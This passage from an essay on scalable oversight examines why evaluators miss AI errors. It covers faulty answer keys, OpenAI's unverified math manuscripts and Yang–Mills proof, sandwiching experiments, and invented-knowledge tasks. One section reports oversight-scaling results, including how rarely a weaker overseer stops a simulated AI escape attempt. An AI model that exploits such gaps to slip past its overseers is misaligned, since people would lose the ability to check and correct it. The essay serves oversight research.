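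Some of the faults were in the wording of the problems, not in the answers. Still, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, while their rankings stayed broadly the same. This would be expected if the old key had rejected correct answers, though removing problems nobody could solve would also raise scores.

OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which automated tests serve as the answer key. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions, so at least 16% of the full set is faulty. The true share could be higher, but this audit can't provide an estimate because OpenAI chose tasks with high failure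 rates rather than a random sample.

Auditing the tasks that models fail works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but poorly for finding tests that accept faulty work, because the model appears to have succeeded on those. These tests are just as harmful to an attribution experiment, because if the answer key and the evaluator both approve a wrong answer, the experimenter never learns that there was a missed error to explain.

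### How a wrong key creates false misses

If an answer key marks a correct AI answer as wrong and the evaluator accepts that answer, the experimenter records a missed error even though the answer contained no error.

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 answers from an AI, accepting every correct answer and catching 60% of the real errors. The answer key is wrong for 5% of the problems the AI solved and 5% of those it didn't, and a wrong key never matches a wrong answer from the AI. The table compares an AI that answers 900 problems correctly with one that answers 980 correctly.

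| | 900 correct | 980 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 20 |
| Real errors that the evaluator misses | 40 | 8 |
| Correct answers that the key rejects | 45 | 49 |
| Missed errors on record | 85 | 57 |
| Share of those that are false | 53% | 86% |

The key is equally bad in both columns, but false misses make up a larger share of the misses in the second because the better AI makes fewer real errors for the evaluator to miss. A key that was good enough for testing the oversight of a weak model can therefore be useless for a strong one.

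False misses also distort the search for causes. Suppose the experimenter gives the evaluator of the better AI both the missing facts and enough reasoning help to catch all 20 real errors. True detection rises from 60% to 100%. But the answer key lists 69 errors, of which 20 are real and 49 are false, so the recorded rate rises only from 12 out of 69 (17%) to 20 out of 69 (29%). The experimenter would conclude that most misses have a cause that neither knowledge nor reasoning help can remove.

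A wrong answer key can cause a worse failure in the supplied-knowledge condition. The experimenter takes the missing facts from whatever justifies the key, so one of them may be false. An evaluator who trusts that fact will reject a correct answer. The experimenter then records that the evaluator caught an error and attributes the supposed original miss to a knowledge gap, even though the evaluator was right to accept the answer the first time.

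### Specialists with little to add

Even with a correct answer key, an experimenter usually depends on specialists for the missing knowledge or reasoning. In *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI researchers asked physicians to write the best replies they could to health questions, in some cases working from AI models' replies. The physicians improved on replies from September 2024 models, but on average they did not improve on replies from April 2025 models.

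The scores came from an AI grader that applied criteria physicians had written for each conversation. Physicians could evidently still say what a good reply should contain, so a kind of answer key still existed. But they had trouble adding anything to the AI's reply, and an experimenter trying to help an evaluator would need roughly that from them.

This is only indirect evidence about missed errors. A reply that nobody can improve may contain no errors. Physicians also rarely write long messages to chatbot users, and a physician with little practice writing such replies may still notice a dangerous dose in one.

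### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

A new theorem has no prepared answer, so somebody has to check the proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers the company's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians much more to check.

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It published the results it considered significant as 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal check might contain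 errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, it is harder to judge how often the model writes a convincing but invalid proof.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found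 the problems.

The sign error is a poor example of work beyond human understanding. A mathematician who looks at the right line can usually see that a plus should be a minus, without new facts or unusually deep reasoning. Quite possibly, nobody read that line closely before publication. According to Fakti.bg, an OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification. If no evaluator examined a manuscript, we don't need a gap in knowledge or reasoning to explain why its errors were missed.

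Formal checking covers less than half of the collection. Many manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised this way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers have some Lean code. It also reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. This would be a considerable achievement, but it leaves the conjecture itself without a formal check.

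Xena also lists checks to make before trusting AI-generated Lean code, such as whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper and whether the code compiles. By 12 November, nobody had done them systematically for the whole collection. The post gives no reason to expect failures and says that nothing prevents people from doing the checks.

For the rest, mathematicians have to read the papers, and some have found this nearly impossible. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and told Scientific American, according to Infobae, that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had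 emailed them. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better in at least one respect, their citation of other people's work.

An expert may fail to follow a paper because its argument uses ideas that no human has (a knowledge gap), because the chain of inference is too long (a reasoning gap), or because the paper is badly written. Bad writing can make any argument look like a case of either gap. If Lee's colleague could follow a clear rewrite of the same proof, his trouble with the original would not be evidence that the mathematics was beyond him.

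Lee also used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to assess the release, and it labeled at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Until someone establishes whether that result is correct, no one can tell whether the model detected an error or raised a false alarm. The judgment of an expert who reads the paper and finds nothing wrong can't be scored until then either.

If a careful review takes two working weeks per manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of one person's work. A team of 300 suitable specialists could finish in about five weeks. This estimate is optimistic, since Lee notes that reviewing some long technical papers takes years. Suitable specialists may also be scarce. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI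 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and just one formally verified.

Verification was still far from complete in late November. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious, in some proofs. One manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. Nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim was not sure that anyone understood it. If it contains an error, later work that relies on it will be affected too, just as OpenAI had to withdraw two manuscripts because of an error in a third.

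### A confirmed proof that its reviewers don't fully understand

The collection did not include the most closely reviewed of OpenAI's autumn results. On 26 October, the company announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use Yang–Mills equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians want proof that the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. This is the first part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. The new proof does not address the second part, which concerns the masses of the particles that the theory predicts.

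OpenAI left the release of the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists under David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal proof.

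On 10 November, the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean proof, which is about a million lines of code. It continued to withhold the 1,147 pages written for humans. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee's members said they "do not claim to fully understand" those pages.

The requirements failed in the opposite order on FrontierMath, where experts understood the problems well enough to repair a faulty key. In this case, a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but the people best placed to explain it can't yet do so in full. An experimenter could score an evaluator's verdict on the formal theorem, but would struggle to give the evaluator only the missing knowledge, because someone would first have to understand the proof well enough to separate the facts from the reasoning.

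Even the verdict covers less than it appears to. In a fourth statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was a little too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. (The paper and the Lean code can also differ in their arguments, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports of OpenAI's earlier proof for the Navier–Stokes problem.)

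The mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejects the announcement for a related reason. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes proofs of "weak existence", which show that a series of approximations has a limit but do not establish enough about the limit's properties. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence. Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the dispute.

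If Woit is right, an evaluator who approved OpenAI's claim to have solved the existence part of the prize problem would have missed an error, even though every line of the Lean proof is valid. An answer key must therefore specify which claim it applies to, because a computer check of the formal theorem does not settle whether OpenAI described that theorem correctly.

The committee released the rest of its material on 25 November, after much criticism of the secrecy, and marked each item as unassessed. The material included claims about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, and about a larger theory meant to unify several forces. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the assessments of these claims highly incomplete and says the finished assessments for pure Yang–Mills theory mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the prose claims.

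### Work nobody has checked and work nobody can check

Many of these faults have been partly repaired, which is a reason for optimism. Epoch AI corrected its key. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts within days. The Yang–Mills committee noticed that the formal theorem was too weak and tested a stronger one. In such cases, an experimenter could wait for the corrected answer key and rescore old results without running the evaluators again.

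Waiting for a review leaves faulty keys in use. Epoch AI finished the main FrontierMath collection in February 2025, so researchers used a faulty key for more than a year. Rescoring also can't undo the effect of a false hint that an evaluator received during the experiment. Reviewers can miss faults too. If the AI models that help check a key share its mistake, they may not flag it for a human.

A late answer key can arrive only if someone can settle the disputed cases, as people could for FrontierMath and the sign error. The unread manuscripts and untested Lean statements are mostly unchecked rather than impossible to check, because the obstacles known so far are time, bad writing and a shortage of specialists. The Hodge proof is harder to classify, since Kim's doubt that anyone understands it could reflect how few people have tried.

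Even the Yang–Mills proof may be less unfamiliar to mathematicians than its length suggests, because it builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told The Economist, in the article that Mint carried, that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the work mainly needed more human effort, and enough effort could still produce an explanation. Evidence that nobody can check the proof would require specialists to have the complete text, ample time and a clear exposition, and still be unable to say whether particular steps were sound. Outsiders have had the 1,147 pages only since 25 November, far too short a time for that test.

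## Sandwiching: running the experiment below expert level

Researchers who can't find anyone to check the hardest AI work can study oversight on easier work. In sandwiching, they choose a task that an AI model does better than its evaluators but worse than human experts. The evaluators then supervise the model, and the experts can judge whether they succeeded. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into a procedure and tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

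### Three roles and two loops

Bowman and colleagues explain the design with an example from Cotra, in which people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. It could probably give good advice in some cases, but nobody can count on it to do so.

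The non-expert participants want good advice but lack the knowledge or skill to recognise it reliably. They are allowed to question, prompt or retrain the model, but they cannot ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. For example, they might ask the same question in several ways and accept only answers that stay consistent and come with sensible evidence. They keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model is reliable, a process called the inner loop.

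The experts, clinicians in this example, then compare the model's advice with that of a model prepared under their own supervision. If the non-experts' model falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. At the end of this outer loop, they judge whether any methods of that type work and, if none does, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do.

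The experts stay out of the inner loop because the people who supervise a superhuman system will have no expert to ask. If a clinician corrected even a few answers, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the method or the corrections had produced the result. Researchers ultimately want a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop.

Sandwiching restores the answer key, one of the three things that an attribution experiment requires. The expert usually also has the missing knowledge and deeper reasoning, but the rules keep them from the participants. Sandwiching alone therefore measures whether an oversight method helped, but not whether it closed a gap in knowledge or in reasoning. An experimenter could test this in a follow-up study. Once the clinicians have found a dangerous dose that the participants missed, they could tell a new group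 the safe limit for that drug, and help another group work through the dose calculation without giving them any new medical facts.

Using the expert's verdict as an answer key also assumes that the expert and the participants want the same thing. A clinician and a patient who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a treatment is worth its side effects. One of Cotra's early critics raised this problem for moral questions, where experts and non-experts can give different answers without either side being mistaken.

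### Ten participants and two kinds of question

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using the answer keys from two existing sets of multiple-choice questions in place of experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. It is far behind current systems, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

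One set of questions, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams at high-school, undergraduate and professional level. The other, QuALITY, tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. Most people would need 15 to 30 minutes to read such a story, but participants had five minutes per question. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without the model, web search or any other resource.

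The results below leave out one participant per task. The combined answers come from a vote that gives more weight to confident participants.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with model, combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
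| Published expert estimate | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, the average participant gained 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY and beat the model's best result on both, which was the encouraging part of the experiment. The combined answers improved by 12 points on MMLU and 36 on QuALITY. If the questions are treated as random samples, each of these two gains has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 12-point gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

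The two excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Sandwiching requires participants who perform worse than the model on their own, so there was a good reason to exclude these two. But including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, and the gains from assistance would shrink unless the model helped them as much as it helped the others. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing strong performers makes it harder to observe cases in which assistance doesn't help.

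Some of the remaining mistakes were missed errors in the sense used here. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim from the model because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to challenge it. Even high confidence did not reliably indicate a correct answer. On MMLU, about 16 of the 84 combined answers with 99% confidence, the highest possible, were wrong. On QuALITY, about 11 of the 89 answers at that level were wrong.

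Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible for people supervising a superhuman system. They don't seem to have learned much from this, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But seeing the answers did spare them the harder job of deciding for themselves when their method was good enough to trust.

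### What the contrast between the tasks can show

MMLU mainly creates a knowledge gap, because people can't recall facts they never learned, however long they think (although some questions also involve calculation). In timed QuALITY, the gap comes from limited time, which in turn limits access to the text. Participants could read well enough and had the whole story on screen, but couldn't finish reading it in five minutes.

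The combined scores are only weak evidence that an AI assistant closes access gaps better than knowledge gaps. Assistance recovered 36 of the 43.5 points between unaided participants and the expert estimate on QuALITY, and 12 of 24 on MMLU. But the expert figure for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would perform, and the two tasks had different participants and questions. Voting also explains part of the contrast. Combining unaided answers raised accuracy by 9 points on MMLU and by only 1 on QuALITY, probably because people who have studied different subjects can fill in for one another better than four people who have all skimmed the same story. Pooling had therefore closed some of the knowledge gap on MMLU before the model helped. For average individual scores, the gains differ by only 10 points, with a standard error that could be as high as 9.

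The more serious obstacle is that a chat assistant can give facts and reasoning in the same reply, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. Participants' notes give some clues. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions and individual facts before asking about the question itself. This suggests that the model often supplied knowledge and the participant did much of the reasoning. But participants also found that the model gave better answers when asked to work through its steps, so it did some of the reasoning too. On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the model to quote the part of the story that contained the answer, which is close to a supplied-knowledge condition.

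QuALITY also has a rough version of the extra-time condition, because its 93.5% estimate comes from people without the five-minute limit. Time alone appears to fix most of the misses. But a reader with another 20 minutes also learns what happens in the rest of the story, so the improvement doesn't establish a reasoning gap. To separate missing information from too little time to reason, an experimenter could let everyone finish the story and then vary how long they have to think about the question. Another group could get the relevant passages but only a minute to use them.

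### A sandwich without experts or, mostly, people

Later work has moved from exam questions to open-ended tasks. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask an AI to build a website but cannot specify everything that a professional would, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. They started from real websites and used language models to write a detailed requirements document for each, which represented what the user truly wanted. The AI under test saw only a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform, and had to work out the rest by asking questions.

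Zhou and colleagues' system divides the project into a tree of small decisions. The user mostly selects or ranks options, but can also say they don't know or don't care. After each set of answers, the system revises the remaining questions. It then passes the collected preferences to a model that writes its own requirements document. The score is the share of the original requirements that this document satisfies.

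In most of the study, AI models took the human roles, with DeepSeek-R1 acting as the non-expert user on 37 test cases and a Qwen model scoring the documents. The main result, a 54% improvement over ordinary conversation (from 0.359 to 0.554), comes from the most favourable comparison, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the documents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score rose 9%, from 0.565 to 0.618. Weighting the document's five parts equally reduces the Gemini improvement to 31%, from 0.403 to 0.528. Zhou and colleagues also hired one human non-expert for ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

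This is useful evidence about how to draw out what users want, but it is little help in understanding missed errors. The simulated user had the complete list of requirements from the start, and the model that wrote the documents did not. The AI therefore needed knowledge from the evaluator, whereas an evaluator who misses an error needs knowledge from the AI. The simulated user was also a capable model instructed to behave like a non-expert. A model that pretends not to know something may not make the same mistakes as a person who really doesn't know it.

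The system's questions also combine the two kinds of aid. Breaking the project into small choices makes the reasoning easier, but the user may also learn from the options which choices exist. When Zhou and colleagues tested parts of the system separately, closed questions alone improved the score for a website's core functions by 4.7%, and a version with the evolving tree improved it by 11.7%. They compared features of the software, so these results don't separate the user's knowledge from the user's reasoning.

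### Results that researchers have not yet published

Evaluators who lack expertise, as in the medical example, are the most realistic choice for a sandwiching experiment, but it is hard to list everything they lack. A clinician has facts, vocabulary and years of practice in combining them, which an experimenter can't fit on one page. If the experimenter instead limits the evaluators' time or how much of the text they can read, the experimenter knows what was withheld and can give it back. However, the result may not carry over to evaluators who could read everything and still fail to understand it.

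Researchers can also create a gap from their finished but unpublished work. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten mathematical questions from their own research and briefly kept the answers encrypted. OpenAI was among those that attempted the project's problems. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the community had a week to work on the questions before the solutions came out. The organisers set no rules for taking part and didn't grade the attempts, so the first batch was more of an informal experiment than a measurement. They ran the second batch as a formal benchmark and graded it between March and June 2026.

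*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as an independent assessment of AI systems on new mathematics, with problems from many fields and solutions that have never appeared online. A model therefore can't succeed by remembering or looking up the published proof. Exam questions offer much less protection against this. Bowman and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions like theirs are fairly common on the web and that their model had been trained for the task to some extent.

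A contributor's unpublished proof is still an incomplete answer key, because it shows that the statement is true but gives only one way to prove it. An AI may take a different route and make a mistake that has no counterpart in the contributor's proof. Someone must then read the AI's argument line by line, although a person who has already solved the problem is well placed to do so.

Unpublished work can also be used to test AI on less structured research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In this "shadow evaluation", the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards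 answering either research question.

The original authors judged the work in place of blind peer reviewers, whom Kirgis and colleagues consider overstretched and inconsistent. The authors should be better at recognising superficial progress because they have worked on the question themselves. But they may also be too attached to their own approach and undervalue a good answer that looks nothing like it. Two papers are too few to estimate how often either happens.

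In First Proof and the shadow evaluations, the people with the unpublished knowledge do the judging, so there is a top layer of the sandwich but no bottom layer. An experimenter could add the bottom layer by asking other specialists to review the same AI work. Some would receive an unpublished lemma from the original authors, while others would receive extra time or a breakdown of the argument. The original authors' verdict would serve as the answer key. This experiment would test attribution using knowledge that almost nobody has, and it would have to finish before publication, because any reviewer could look up the result afterward.

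### Why self-derived knowledge stays outside the test

In every sandwiching experiment, the expert relies on knowledge that humans already have. The clinicians learned theirs from teachers and books, and the facts behind the MMLU questions are in textbooks. The contributors to First Proof know things that no textbook contains, but they worked these out themselves and can explain them to colleagues. When an AI's knowledge is self-derived, by definition no human has it, so no one can play the expert. Someone who learns enough from the AI's result to judge it has acquired that knowledge, so the experimenter can no longer use the result to study knowledge that no human has.

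This is the positivity problem again, and adding participants, subjects or exam questions doesn't solve it. An experimenter could come closest by testing evaluators on AI discoveries that they haven't heard of but that a few specialists have since understood. Such a sample would leave out the discoveries that specialists could not understand, which matter most here.

A sandwiching experiment can also stop working as models improve. If a model becomes better than the clinicians at judging medical errors, the clinicians' verdicts are no longer a reliable answer key, and the researchers need a harder task or a better expert.

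### Extrapolating past the best human

Cotra expected models to eventually surpass the best experts. Suppose a method helps people at several skill levels match the judgment of more skilled people, across several subjects, without building the experts' knowledge into the tools. She sees no particular reason why it would stop working when the model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. She also suggests ways to check this without an unaided expert, such as giving both experts and non-experts AI assistance or judging predictions with hindsight.

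The argument is reasonable for differences in skill. An oversight method need not suddenly work differently when a model overtakes the world's best radiologist. But crossing that point can also change whether anyone is able to explain the missing knowledge. Below it, someone can, and a model trained on human writing was probably trained on such explanations. If an AI has only just derived the knowledge, there may be no textbook explanation for the model to imitate. A model only slightly better than humans overall could derive one such fact, while a much stronger model could still make an error that any accountant would notice.

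Some of the strategies that Bowman and colleagues observed would probably carry over better than others. Asking the model about each possible answer in a fresh conversation can reveal inconsistencies, whatever the source of the model's knowledge, but not an error that the model makes consistently. Asking for a quotation works only if the answer appears in a text that the evaluator has reason to trust. Collecting definitions before asking the main question depends on the definitions being right, and nobody else can confirm the definition of a concept that the AI invented.

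One early critic doubted that the method would succeed even below expert level. He compared the non-expert and the model to a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. The critic still expected their contract to be worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. People have faced this problem for centuries, and he thought they had not found a good solution. He estimated an 80% chance that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that works across subjects would require a major conceptual advance.

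One reply to this objection was that the owner could study law for a year. That may well work, and with enough AI assistance something similar might become practical. But the owner can study law because lawyers have written it down and teach it. An evaluator would have to rediscover knowledge the AI derived itself, or learn it from the AI, so the reply answers the objection only for ordinary expertise.

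Another critic saw value in having experts who are harder to fool than the participants, but warned against consulting them too many times. Each pass through the outer loop gives researchers another chance to find a method that satisfies the experts by luck. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 useless methods passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers can reduce this risk by saving some subjects and experts for a single final test.

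Researchers could also test part of Cotra's extrapolation by developing a method with high-school students and undergraduates, predicting how much it will help graduate students, and then checking the prediction. Several correct predictions in a row would be good evidence that the method keeps working as skill increases, though each would still involve material that humans understand.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide a quantitative picture of what happens as the gap widens. They had AI models oversee other AI models in four games, including a debate and a search for deliberately faulty code. They gave each model Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, for its play as overseer and as opponent. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

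p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. Its chance of winning drops only to 47% if the opponent is 20 points ahead, but to 9% if the gap is 400 points. This supports Cotra's claim about models that are slightly ahead, but gives little reason for confidence in overseeing models that are far ahead.

The ratings in this formula measure skill at a particular game. To relate them to general capability, Engels and colleagues fitted a line that is flat at first, rises once a model is capable enough to play, and flattens again when further capability stops helping. The slope varies between games, so the same gap in general capability can have very different effects. At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer and 51.7% of the time in debate. The debate figure is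 close to chance, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time. These estimates assume the best possible number of intermediate AI overseers between the weak model and the strong one.

The gradual decline is partly an assumption, because the formula makes p change smoothly with the ratings and the fitted line can bend only where the data bend. If evaluators fail abruptly once no human has the relevant knowledge, games between models would not reveal it. In the faulty-code game, for instance, the opponent must provide an input that triggers the fault, so an answer key always exists. The fit also reduces a model's knowledge and reasoning to one general score, so it can't separate knowledge gaps from reasoning gaps.

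## Tasks built on invented knowledge

In sandwiching, it is hard to list everything that the non-experts lack. An invented-knowledge task avoids this difficulty because it takes place in an artificial world whose facts the experimenter makes up and nobody else knows in advance. The experimenter can derive the answer key from those facts and can give any of them to one group of evaluators while withholding it from another, which restores the control condition. The drawback is that a made-up fact may behave differently from a fact that an AI worked out.

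### Two worlds with the same structure

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) had language models turn 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 6,290 linked pages. They made two versions of the pages, one with the real names and one with new names for people, places and organisations. Ryan Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, for example, and Vancouver becomes Metronis. The new names are consistent with each other, so George Vancouver, the city's namesake, becomes Altheon Metronis. Gu and colleagues also shifted all dates by the same amount and left out measurements, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under a new name. Finally, they told a model that each renamed page described something real, asked it to guess what, and deleted the pages it guessed correctly.

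Every question exists in both worlds. One asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds, or Derek Veylan, was born. Answering it means joining two facts from different pages, and the hardest of the 1,200 questions require four. The reasoning is the same in both worlds, so a difference in scores should come from what the model remembers about the real one. Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage gap:

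KA = P(real) − P(synthetic),

where P is the model's score in each world. The scores below are for GPT-5-mini and measure the overlap in words between its answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the model could use | Real names | Invented names | KA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only (closed-book) | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One search for relevant pages | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
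| The right pages, among ten | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

With invented names, supplying the right pages raised the score from 0.2 to 90.1, so nearly all of the closed-book failures were knowledge gaps. The cause is less clear with real names. A model that fails without the pages may never have learned one of the facts, or it may have learned both and failed to combine them, and supplying the pages could fix either problem.

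The last row also indicates that the invented names don't distort the comparison by making the text harder to follow. When models had the right pages, GPT-5-mini did about equally well in both worlds, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 9.2 points higher with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts distract models from what is on the page.

A single search helped in both worlds but widened the gap between them, because the search system found 56% of the needed pages in the real-name world and only 45% in the invented one. Alternating between search and reasoning narrowed the gap. This seems to have helped with reasoning, but it also supplied more facts, raising the share of needed pages found in the invented world to 52%.

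In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. Without the text of the pages, GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of the cases with real names and 19.8% of those with invented names. With the text, it succeeded in 52.3% and 30.6%. A gap of almost 22 points remained even though the model could read equivalent pages in both cases. With real names, it could also use facts from pages it had not yet visited. For example, it could use the fact that Ghent is in Belgium to infer that the Ghent page is probably close to pages about Brussels.

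### From solving to evaluating

These results are about models that answer questions. To test evaluators, the experimenter must write reports in which some answers are wrong. One report might give the wrong birthplace for Derek Veylan, while another gives the right birthplace and draws the wrong conclusion from it. An evaluator has to know the birthplace to detect the first error, but mainly needs reasoning to detect the second. The experimenter must also include correct reports, because otherwise an evaluator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. A solver without the pages scores close to zero, but an evaluator who guesses will be right about half the time if half the reports are faulty. Evaluators should therefore have to identify the error as well as reject the report.

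The planted errors also have to be plausible. If a report says that the city of Metronis was named after Caleb Ardent, anyone can reject it without knowing anything else about either, because the names don't match. Consistent renaming makes the invented world coherent but leaves clues like this.

The AI that writes the reports could have the whole collection of pages while the evaluator has only some of them, much like the readers in the sandwiching experiment who had too little time to finish a story. Gu and colleagues suggest renaming entire programming libraries and their functions, which would match code review more closely. A reviewer cannot remember how a renamed function behaves, so the experimenter controls what they know about it by choosing which documentation to show them. The reviewer would be much like someone at Moonwell who didn't know the price feed's unit.

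### Why a supplied fact may not help

Supplying facts looks easy in SynthWorlds, where the questions are short and the pages are clear. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or collect 500 bodies of unfamiliar material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on the hardest tasks, in which models had to work out laws from data or reason about simulated environments. Newer models may well do better. Many failures came from ignoring the supplied material, and others from trouble with long texts or detailed instructions.

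Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, came closer to a true supplied-knowledge condition. They listed the facts required for each of 1,500 problems and asked each model about every fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the model's most common answer was wrong, then gave the model only the facts it lacked. The table shows how often a model reached the right answer through reasoning consistent with every required fact.

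| Task | Model | No facts supplied | Missing facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent facts | Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% |
| Questions about recent facts | Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| Programming | Qwen-3 1.7B | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Programming | GPT-4.1-mini | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4.1-mini | 79.3% | 86.4% |

The small Qwen model needed little more than the missing facts to answer the questions, but the larger Llama model hardly benefited from them. Someone who tested only Llama might conclude that its failures were unrelated to missing knowledge, even though Feng and colleagues had shown that it lacked some of the facts.

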